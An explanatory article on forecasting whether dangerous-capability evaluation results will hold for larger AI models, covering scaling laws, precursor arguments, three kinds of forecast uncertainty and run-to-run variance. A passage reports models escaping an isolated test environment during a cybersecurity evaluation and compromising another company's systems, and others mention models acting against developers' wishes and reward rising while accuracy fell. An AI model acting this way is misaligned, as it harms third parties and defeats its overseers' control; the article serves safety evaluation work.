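# Predicting whether evaluation results will hold for larger AI models: three kinds of uncertainty and how to reduce them

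## What does it mean to carry an evaluation result over to a larger model?

Developers test large AI models for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The results describe the model tested, but many of the decisions based on them are about the next model, which will usually be larger and hasn't been trained yet. Developers have to decide whether to start training it and how tightly to secure it, and judge whether protective measures will be ready in time. Using today's results for this means extrapolating from a pattern in smaller models to a size nobody has observed.

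### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early statement of the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test only what it can do. The paper lists cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems among the capabilities worth testing.

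*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators first identify a threat, which is a particular way the model could cause harm. They cannot stage a real attack, so they design proxy tasks that stand in for parts of it. They then try to get the model to complete the tasks, and a high enough pass rate (the share of tasks completed) triggers some action, such as withholding the model from release.

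The proxies can mislead. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. Writing a protocol was a proxy for the dangerous act, and it apparently overstated how much AI helps people carry out that act.

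Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do, matters at least as much. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of memory flaws. When another team gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several.

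A pass rate means little without a capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which a developer has said it will act. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company first judged that its model Astra might reach this level, then concluded after more tests that it did. Both judgements were about Astra itself, which OpenAI could test again.

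### Two claims that are easy to run together

A developer who reports a low pass rate may mean that this model cannot do the dangerous task, or that the next, larger model will not be able to do it either. The first claim is already hard to support. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent, because better elicitation might always uncover it. Still, a sceptic can test the first claim further by going back to the model with better tools and more attempts. Only the second claim is an extrapolation. It has every weakness of the first and also depends on an assumption about how capability changes with scale, and there is not yet a model on which to check it.

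One reason to predict a larger model's results, rather than wait to test it, is that a model can cause harm before it is released. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

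Time is another reason, because experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harmful things can take months, while models change from week to week. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a regression that predicts this help, or uplift, from a new model's scores on cheap public benchmarks. Human trials would be kept for spot checks and for cases where the prediction crosses a set limit. This would save months, but the benchmarks can't be run until the new model exists.

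Developers also need to predict capabilities to keep their own safety commitments. Anthropic's original safety policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, which required some idea of when they would reach it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, let it deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and what counts as far enough depends on how quickly capability grows. Regulators face the same difficulty, since frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

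The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, advises caution with projections of how capabilities might evolve and calls them "indicative only".

### What "larger" can mean

A forecast can extrapolate along any of several measures of scale. The parameter count, N, is the number of adjustable values in a model. The amount of training data, D, is usually measured in tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly 6ND for ordinary language models. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters would train on 200 billion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

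Loss is a different sort of variable because it measures a result. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the loss is the average penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as the common measure of progress across developers. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems.

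Models with similar pretraining loss can differ considerably in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but general capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with openly downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier.

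A general capability score combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so that models which took different tests can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) built one such scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This rate is measured against release date, which is the easiest variable to obtain but probably the hardest to interpret. Release date stands in for how much money developers spend and how quickly they find better methods, and both can change without warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the logarithm of perplexity against release date for OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend from dates alone would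 have missed this sevenfold acceleration.

The developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data and compute, and so knows them before training starts, whereas loss and capability scores can be measured only once a model exists. A forecast for an untrained model therefore usually starts from compute.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and the standard description is a power law:

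L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the gap above the floor, and α (alpha) sets how fast the gap shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−α). Researchers estimate E, A and α from models they have already trained.

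A more detailed version has separate terms for the model's size and the amount of training data. The best-known fit, by Hoffmann and colleagues, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adopts, is L = 1.69 + 406.4·N^(−0.34) + 410.7·D^(−0.28). For the model with 10 billion parameters (N) and 200 billion training tokens (D), the formula gives a loss (L) of 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28, or about 2.13.

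A loss of 2.13 doesn't directly show whether a model can break into a network, so a second step has to convert loss into a test score, usually with an S-shaped curve. The score stays near zero while loss is high, rises as loss falls through a middle range, and levels off near the maximum. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives the usual reason for going through loss rather than fitting a curve directly from compute to score, which is that accuracy is noisy and moves in discrete jumps, whereas loss is continuous and steadier.

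Suppose a developer has trained four models, using 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, and plans a fifth using 10^25. Researchers call such a series a scaling ladder. The developer tests each model on the same 100 hacking tasks, with the same elicitation effort, and sets the capability threshold at 50 solved tasks.

| Training compute | Loss | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 0 |
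| 10^22 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 5 |
| 10^24 | 1.93 | 27 |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 1.86 | 58 |

The losses follow the power law with E = 1.7, α = 0.15 and A = 0.65, with compute in units of 10^21 operations. The S-curve is 1/(1 + e^(20(L − 1.88))), which equals one half at a loss of 1.88. All four existing models are below the threshold, even the largest by a wide margin, but the forecast puts the fifth model above it. The forecast is also higher on the S-curve than any score the developer has seen, and only two of the four existing models solved anything.

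The method can work well on ordinary benchmarks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used this kind of chain on 17 language tasks, with a separate power law and S-curve for each, and left the largest model out of every fit. The predicted average score for that model was 0.3837, and the measured score was 0.3865 ± 0.0015. However, the model had used only about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, which is small by the standards of frontier models, and none of the tasks were dangerous.

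Dangerous-capability tests tend to suit the method less well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains that published ladders mostly predict multiple-choice results, for which the loss on the correct answer is an obvious intermediate measure. When a model must write working code, many different programs would pass, so it is unclear which loss to use. Measures tied more closely to the task may help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted accuracy from signals based on expert solutions, with an average error of 0.024, compared with 0.059 from general loss and 0.055 from compute. The predictions were for a point about 18 times further along in training, which is not quite the same problem as predicting results for a larger model.

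### The precursor argument

Developers' safety plans mostly rely on a looser argument than a fitted curve. As Barnett and Thiergart reconstruct it in *Declare and Justify*, the argument is that a model must gain some easier capability before it gains the dangerous one. For example, a model will presumably write simple programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. Evaluators therefore test for the easier capability, called the precursor, and if they find it, the developer stops until adequate precautions are in place. Until then, the developer assumes that a limited amount of further scaling is safe, and tests again before exceeding that amount. Some developers call the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability a safety buffer.

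Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions behind this are unjustified. The simplest way it can fail is if the tests are spaced too far apart. In the ladder above, each model uses ten times the compute of the one before. If the dangerous capability needs only four times as much compute as its precursor, the model at 10^24 operations may show neither while the model at 10^25 shows both, so the precursor gives no advance warning. Smaller steps would fix this if anyone knew the size of the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method exists for predicting it.

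More frequent testing does not help if there is no gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability. The two may appear together because some third factor produces both. Or the supposed precursor may not be necessary, because the model reaches the dangerous capability by a route the evaluators never considered. A breakthrough in training, or a better way of eliciting what a model can do, could also raise both at once with no increase in compute. If the risk is misuse by people outside the company, thorough tests before release could in principle still catch the capability in time, provided nobody steals the model first. But those tests may come too late if the model acts against its developer's wishes during training or internal use.

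Barnett and Thiergart also require evaluators to track everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and training methods as well as compute. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides evidence that this matters. It found that judging methods calibrated on earlier models clearly underestimated the mathematical ability of early 2025's reasoning models, which developers had trained in a new way to work through problems at length.

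These arguments describe what could happen but don't establish how often it does. In narrow cases, precursors have given real warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an earlier internal signal to predict when induction heads, small circuits that let a language model continue a repeated pattern, would form in individual training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes work by Snell and colleagues that is more relevant to larger models. They gave small models extra training on a target task, which makes an ability appear at a smaller scale than usual, and could then predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute. If each model in a series is trained with ten times the compute of the one before, that range is too short to reach the next model.

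## What are the three kinds of uncertainty, and how can they be told apart?

A developer can test its existing models carefully, fit a sensible curve to the results, and still get the next model's score badly wrong, for three reasons. Training and testing are partly random, so the new model may turn out better or worse than is typical for its size. The curve's parameters are estimated from a few models and a limited set of tasks, so they may be inaccurate. The curve may also have the wrong shape for models larger than any tested so far.

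Process uncertainty is the spread in results that would remain even if a forecaster knew the true trend exactly, because training runs and test attempts are partly random. Inference uncertainty is doubt about the parameters of an assumed trend, because the forecaster has to estimate them from limited data. Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the assumed trend has the right shape and variables.

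Knowing which kind of uncertainty is largest helps a developer choose a remedy. More test tasks are fairly cheap to buy, for example, but they help little if the main uncertainty is about the shape of the curve.

Statisticians have separated these three kinds of uncertainty for decades under other names, but the split is not an established taxonomy in AI evaluation.

### How the variances add up

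Let Y be the larger model's score, M the functional form of the trend, and θ (theta) the parameters of that form. The variance of Y, given everything the forecaster has observed, is then a sum:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ,M)] + E[Var(E[Y|θ,M]|M)] + Var(E[Y|M])

E means an average, Var means a variance, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula comes from applying the law of total variance twice, first to the choice of form and then to the parameters within each form.

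The process term is E[Var(Y|θ,M)]. A form M and its parameters θ determine the expected score, but an actual model will still score above or below it. The term is the variance of those differences, averaged over the forms and parameters that remain plausible.

The inference term, E[Var(E[Y|θ,M]|M)], measures how much the expected score varies when the form M is fixed but the form's parameters θ range over the values that the data allow. This variance is then averaged over the forms.

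The specification term, Var(E[Y|M]), is the variance between the expected scores that each form gives after averaging over its parameters. Computing it requires a list of forms and a weight for each. A forecaster who considers only one form sets the term to zero, whether or not that form is right.

### Four models and three curves

In this example, a developer trains a new scaling ladder of four models, using 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. It tests each model on 200 independent tasks, and the models solve 4, 8, 16 and 30 of them (2%, 4%, 8% and 15%). The developer wants to predict the pass rate at 10^27 operations, a hundred times the compute of its largest model. To keep the arithmetic short, the curves here relate pass rate directly to compute, leaving out loss.

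Let x be the number of tenfold steps above 10^22, so that x is 3 for the largest existing model and 5 for the planned one. Three candidate curves for the pass rate p are:

- a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, p = 1/(1 + e^(3.89 − 0.72x))
- a power law, p = 0.0203 × 10^(0.293x)
- a logistic curve capped at 30%, p = 0.30/(1 + e^(2.70 − 0.88x))

The cap describes a test on which 70% of the tasks remain unsolvable however large the model gets, perhaps because they are faulty or need a tool that the model doesn't have.

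| Training compute | Measured (%) | Logistic (%) | Power law (%) | Capped logistic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10^23 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 10^24 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 10^25 | 15 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| 10^27 (forecast) | – | 43 | 59 | 25 |

All three curves pass within about half a percentage point of every measurement. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the 15% result is 2.5 points, so misses of that size carry no information about which curve is right. (These are least-squares fits to transformed pass rates. Giving the more precise measurements more weight lowers the power law's forecast to 57% and barely moves the other two.)

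The curves agree because their differences only become significant at higher scores. A logistic curve multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a constant factor at each step, while a power law multiplies p itself. At a pass rate of 2%, the odds and p are almost equal, but at 59% the odds are 1.44 and p is only 0.59, so the curves differ. The capped curve diverges earlier because it begins to flatten at about 15%, which is where the measurements stop. The power law must eventually fail, because it exceeds 100% before 10^28 operations, but that doesn't rule it out at 10^27.

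Even if the plain logistic curve is the right form, its two parameters are estimated from data with 58 solved tasks out of 800. The 95% interval for the expected pass rate at 10^27 is about 24% to 64%. Ten times as many tasks would divide the standard error by the square root of ten and narrow the interval to about 36% to 49%.

Process uncertainty widens the forecast further. Suppose that a model's result varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits when it is retrained from scratch. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 0.3 multiplies the ratio of passes to failures by about 1.35. A shift of one standard deviation down or up would change the 43% forecast to about 36% or 50%, even if the curve and its parameters were exactly right.

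For the plain logistic curve, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for process uncertainty and 10 for inference uncertainty. If the three curves get equal weight, their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If we assume for simplicity that the first two figures hold for every curve, the variances are 52 for process, 102 for inference and 193 for specification, in squared percentage points. The formula adds these to give a total variance of 347, or a standard deviation of nearly 19 points.

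Ten times as many tasks would cut the inference term from 102 to 11, but the total variance would fall only to 256, a standard deviation of 16 points. The forecasts of 25, 43 and 59% would not change. Even with 2,000 tasks, the standard error of the 15% result would be 0.8 points, as large as the largest gap between the fitted curves at that model size.

All this assumes that each of the four existing models is typical of its size. In practice a developer often trains only one model at each size, and that model may be better or worse than typical by chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that when a forecaster extrapolates from a fitted line, such errors distort the forecast most if they are in the smallest and largest models, while an error in the middle of the range isn't amplified at all. If each of the four models varies by 0.3 logits from run to run, the inference interval widens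 from 24–64% to about 17–74%. Testing on ten times as many tasks then narrows it only to about 21–67%. Process uncertainty in the old models has become inference uncertainty about the new one, and testing the same four models more thoroughly won't remove it.

### What would shrink the spread?

The practical way to tell the kinds apart is to ask what would make the spread smaller.

Repeating training runs measures process uncertainty but doesn't remove it. After twenty runs at one size, a developer would have a fairly good estimate of the standard deviation, say, 0.3 logits. But the developer will probably train the next model only once, and that model's result will still differ from the trend by 0.3 logits or so. The part of this uncertainty that comes from testing is easier to reduce, because the developer can run each task many times and average the results.

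Inference uncertainty shrinks as the forecaster collects more of the same kind of data, such as more tasks or more models in the same size range. If ten times as much of this data would cut an interval to about a third of its width, the interval mostly reflects inference uncertainty.

If neither repetition nor more of the same data would help, the uncertainty is about specification, and only a different kind of evidence can reduce it. In the example, that evidence might be a result from a model large enough that the curves predict clearly different scores, or it might be knowledge about the test itself. For instance, the 30% cap becomes much less plausible if human experts can solve nearly all of the tasks with the same tools.

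The same question helps in reading published error bands. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) draws an approximate 90% band around a forecast of loss, and the band widens with distance from the pilot runs. The band covers only inference uncertainty, because it is for the average outcome and takes the power law and the floor as given. A single new run can therefore fall outside it by chance, and all new runs can if the slope changes. To check for these problems, the paper suggests repeating runs from different random starting points and leaving some pilot sizes out of the fit.

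### Cases where the label is unclear

Scatter around a curve that seems random may have a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose that half the models in a long ladder trained on data rich in computer code and score 0.3 logits above the curve, while the other half trained on ordinary text and score 0.3 below it. A forecaster who doesn't know about the difference in data would measure a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and call it process uncertainty. It is a specification problem, because the curve leaves out a variable for the type of training data.

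*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, the apparent noise equals the average noise that would remain if the missing variable were known, plus the average squared error from ignoring it. In this case, the whole variance of 0.09 is squared error. The paper also shows that the apparent noise can be too small for some values of the missing variable, so leaving that variable out doesn't guarantee a cautious forecast.

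Retraining one model with a different random seed and everything else held fixed would expose the mistake, because the result would hardly change. Changing the data mix as well would not expose it, because either change could have caused a difference in the result. Once the forecaster has identified the variable, they still need to know its value for the next model. If the developer hasn't yet chosen the training data, the forecaster should make a separate forecast for each likely choice.

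Variables can be missing from testing as well as from training. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that the usual way of scoring a test treats every error as random, with an average of zero. But AI models' scores also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the generation settings and the surrounding instructions. If a developer changes the standard instructions between testing the old models and the new one, the new model's score may shift in one direction, and adding more tasks will not average out the shift.

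The choice of tasks can create more than one kind of uncertainty, depending on what the developer is forecasting. If the developer wants to forecast the next model's score on the same 200 tasks, the choice adds no uncertainty. The intervals above assume that the developer is instead forecasting the pass rate on a large pool of tasks, of which the 200 are a random sample. The choice then adds inference uncertainty, which testing on more tasks from the pool reduces. But even the whole pool is only a proxy for a real ability, such as breaking into a company's network, and ten times as many tasks of the same design might be just as misleading about that ability.

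Economists have some evidence on how much a change of setting can matter. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) collected groups of studies that estimated similar effects in psychology experiments, microcredit trials and attempts to nudge people's behaviour. They used some studies in each group to predict the result of another, then checked how often their prediction intervals contained it. In all three fields, the intervals were too narrow when they assumed that every study in a group estimated the same quantity. To get the stated coverage, they had to let the true effect vary between studies, and in many groups it varied by substantially more than the reported standard errors.

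Two test suites for the same dangerous capability give different results partly because each has a limited number of tasks and partly because they measure slightly different things. Adding tasks to each suite reduces only the first source of difference. To estimate the second, a developer has to run several suites built independently of one another.

Even the scoring method involves an assumption about what capability is. Most benchmarks report the plain average of correct answers. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates an underlying ability and allows some questions to be more informative than others. Jo and Wilson note that two models with the same average can then receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. A forecaster who switches scoring methods may therefore see a different trend in the same answers.

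The last awkward case is a parameter that belongs to the assumed form but that the data can't determine. In the worked example, a forecaster could use one logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling instead of comparing two curves with ceilings of 100% and 30%. A ceiling of 50% fits every measurement to within 0.2 points and gives a forecast of 33%. The disagreement between curves then formally becomes inference uncertainty about the value of the ceiling.

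*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) studies this problem in formulas for loss. With some sets of training runs, a formula's parameters can change together along what the paper calls a flat direction, with almost no effect on the fit. The paper refitted each formula 30 times to exactly the same data, changing only the random starting points of the fitting software. When there is a flat direction, the refits can produce very different parameters and very different predictions for models that weren't included in the fit. This spread occurs because the data don't determine the parameters. It isn't process uncertainty, even though it comes from random numbers, because those numbers don't affect how any model is trained. Repeating the fit reveals the problem but doesn't solve it.

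For planning purposes, a free ceiling is more like a specification problem than an inference problem. Running ten times as many tasks at the existing model sizes would do little to fix it. One good measurement at a size where the score has started to level off would help much more.

### Older names for the same distinctions

Machine learning researchers most commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Gruber and colleagues define the aleatoric part as the variance that remains in the outcome once the recorded inputs are known, and the epistemic part as everything else. They then divide the epistemic part into estimation uncertainty, which concerns the parameters, and model uncertainty, which concerns the structure. Aleatoric, estimation and model uncertainty correspond closely to process, inference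 and specification uncertainty, respectively.

The finer division matters because the word "epistemic" tends to suggest that more data will help. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, on a toy classification problem, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily along a power law as the number of training examples grew, while aleatoric uncertainty levelled off. But uncertainty about how a trend continues beyond the range of the data doesn't fall in the same way when more data are added within that range. Gruber and colleagues think people ignore model uncertainty because they believe neural networks are flexible enough to fit any pattern, and reply that flexibility doesn't help if a relevant variable is missing from the data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also finds the two-part scheme too crude for language models and calls for classifying uncertainty by source,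 although it is concerned with the reliability of a model's individual answers.

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) is the closest precedent for the three-way split. Draper describes any statistical model as a structure plus parameters whose meaning depends on that structure. He observes that analysts routinely report uncertainty about the parameters but tend to choose one best structure from the data and then proceed as if they knew it was correct. He divides the variance of a prediction into a part within structures and a part between them. The part between structures is the specification term in the formula above, and the part within them combines the process and inference terms.

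One of his examples closely resembles the ladder problem. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The shuttle had flown 23 times before, never below 53°F, and the forecast for this launch was 31°F. Draper fitted six models of how the probability of seal erosion depended on temperature and related conditions. The data strongly contradicted the one that assumed temperature had no effect. The other five were practically indistinguishable across the temperatures already flown, but their average estimates of the probability of erosion at 31°F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

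An earlier analysis had used only one of these models, a logistic curve in temperature, and reported a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1. Draper used all six models, weighted by how well each explained the data, and got an interval of 0.33 to 1. The variance was about twice what the logistic curve alone implied, and about 30% of it came from differences between the model structures. The extra uncertainty didn't change the conclusion, because the launch looked unacceptably dangerous either way.

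In his other main example it might have changed decisions. In 1980 a working group at Stanford forecast oil prices using ten economic models and twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the main scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between the models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The range had left out differences between scenarios and ordinary prediction error. When Draper included both, the standard deviation rose to about $30. Differences between scenarios accounted for 40% of the variance, differences between the economic models for another 40%, and prediction error for 20%. Draper had to assume the size of the prediction error because the group had never estimated it.

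Engineers and physicists encountered the same problem in computer simulations. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) deals with simulators such as those that predict where radioactive material will settle after an accident. Users adjust the simulator's unknown inputs until its output matches observations, then use it to predict. According to uq4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, Kennedy and O'Hagan define model inadequacy as the difference between the true average behaviour of the real process and the simulator's output at the true values of its inputs. This definition excludes random variation in the real process, because it uses the average, and errors in estimating the inputs, because it uses their true values. Model inadequacy therefore corresponds to specification uncertainty.

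They also note that if the simulator is wrong, it isn't clear what the "true" value of an input means under their definition, because no value makes the output correct. The slope of a scaling law with the wrong shape has the same problem. Gruber and colleagues describe the standard answer, which is to define the target as the parameter values that bring the assumed form closest to reality, on average, over the kind of data collected. With more data, the usual estimates converge on those values even though the form is wrong. Inference uncertainty therefore still has a meaning when the curve is wrong, but a large dataset can produce a very narrow interval around a bad forecast.

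Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the inadequacy from the mismatch between the observations and the best-fitting output, then correct the predictions for it. This works only if there is a mismatch. In the four-model example every curve misses the data by half a point or less, so there would be almost nothing to estimate the correction from. In *Research Challenges in VUQ*, a set of lecture slides on validating predictions, Moser (2012) holds that extrapolating at all is justified only if the observed quantities are sensitive to every uncertainty that the predicted quantity is sensitive to. The example fails this condition because the cap changes the fitted values by well under a point but lowers the forecast by 18 points.

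### Does the split depend on the model chosen?

The main objection to this division is that the boundaries between the kinds of uncertainty depend on the analyst's choices. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die throw, whose result is pure chance to someone who records nothing about it but would be predictable to someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation. They conclude that the kinds can be told apart only relative to a particular model and dataset. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) similarly describes the boundary between randomness and ignorance as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis.

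The objection is correct, as the cases above show. Recording the data mix turns apparent luck into an effect the forecaster can predict, and letting the ceiling vary turns a choice between curves into a parameter to estimate. But the split is still useful despite this relabelling. If a forecaster merges two curves into one family and gives each possibility the same weight as before, some variance moves from the specification term to the inference term, but the total stays the same. The remedy doesn't change either, because the developer still needs a measurement from a model whose score has begun to level off. Nor does the split have to hold universally. A developer planning its next experiment has a particular set of recorded variables, results and a budget, and can work out what would narrow the forecast given those.

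More troublingly, the specification variance also depends on which curves the forecaster includes and how much weight each one gets. In the worked example, equal weights gave a specification variance of 193. A forecaster who puts 80% on the plain logistic curve and 10% on each of the others gets 58, without having learned anything new. The specification variance therefore partly reflects the forecaster's opinion, and readers can judge it only if the forecaster publishes the separate forecasts and the weights alongside the total. Draper recommends this, and he also checked that other reasonable weights left his conclusions about oil prices much the same.

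No choice of weights can account for a curve that is missing from the list. The specification term measures disagreement between the candidates, so it can be small while the error is large if all of them are wrong in the same direction. Fauriat writes that what an analysis leaves out does not widen the error bars; "it does not appear at all". Draper's wider oil forecast, which included all twelve scenarios, still put the first percentile at about $14, just above the actual price. He considered reserving some probability for an unlisted "other" possibility, but concluded that he could not work out how much to reserve or where to put it.

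## How different would the result be if the same model were trained and tested again?

The worked example assumed that a model's score would vary by 0.3 logits if the developer trained it again from scratch. That figure is hard to check for frontier models because developers usually train each of their largest models only once. Researchers have trained smaller models many times and found that the variation depends heavily on the task. The repeat runs score almost the same on some benchmarks, but on other tasks some of the retrained models nearly always succeed and the rest nearly always fail.

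### Where the randomness comes in

Training starts from random values for the model's parameters (its weights), and developers shuffle the training data. A number called a seed fixes these random choices, so researchers can repeat a run with only the seed changed. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and has to choose one to build on. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, involves more shuffling, and in reinforcement learning the model also learns from its own randomly sampled attempts. The finished model usually samples its answers too, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

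A developer with a single frontier run can measure some of this variation. It can give the model each task many times, test several neighbouring checkpoints and, if it is willing to pay for it, repeat the post-training from the same pretrained model. But it would need a second pretraining run to measure the effect of different initial weights or a different data order.

### Initial weights and data order

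*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of initial weights and data order separately in a model with 300 million parameters, training five copies for each comparison. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the result fits earlier findings that one small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. Holding the data order fixed therefore removes little of the variation between runs.

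On the S-curve from the first section's hacking example, even a 0.008 difference in loss would shift the result by 0.16 logits, or about four percentage points for a model that solves half the tasks. That curve was only an illustration, and a small model trained on 200 million tokens may vary more between training runs than a large one.

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured scores directly, and on larger models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. The table gives results for four of their benchmarks, with the spread converted into logits.

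| Benchmark | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Standard deviation (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 39.7 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.9 | 1.75 | 0.17 |

All four are well below 0.3 logits. The two that vary most are also the most like dangerous-capability tests, because scores are low and the model has to write a solution rather than pick one. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so a few lucky answers move the score noticeably. Madaan and colleagues note that a developer can use a single run to compute the error that comes from having a limited number of questions, but can't measure the variation between seeds from that run.

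Retrained copies of a model can have similar scores but get different questions right. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different initial weights and data order. Accuracy was mostly consistent within each size, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a developer is worried about one particular task, such as a specific step in an attack, the average score probably understates how much the result could change in a rerun.

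Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, so a developer who had repeated training only at the four smaller sizes would have seen no outliers in forty runs.

### Checkpoints, post-training and sampled answers

A model's score also fluctuates within a training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of fluctuation with the variation between seeds, using ten models of that size with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmark scores that fluctuated more at the end of training also varied more between seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

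Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can show which tests are noisy without any extra training. It doesn't show how much the results would change if the model were trained again, because neighbouring checkpoints share the same initial weights and nearly all of their training. If the run turned out unusually well or badly, all of them will reflect it.

The choice of checkpoint can matter more in reinforcement learning, where the training signal is an unreliable measure of performance. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

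Estimates of how much chance in post-training affects results vary widely. *MLToolBench* (2026) ran reinforcement learning three times on a 35-billion-parameter model, starting each time from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The better of its two methods gave success rates of 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% on familiar kinds of task.

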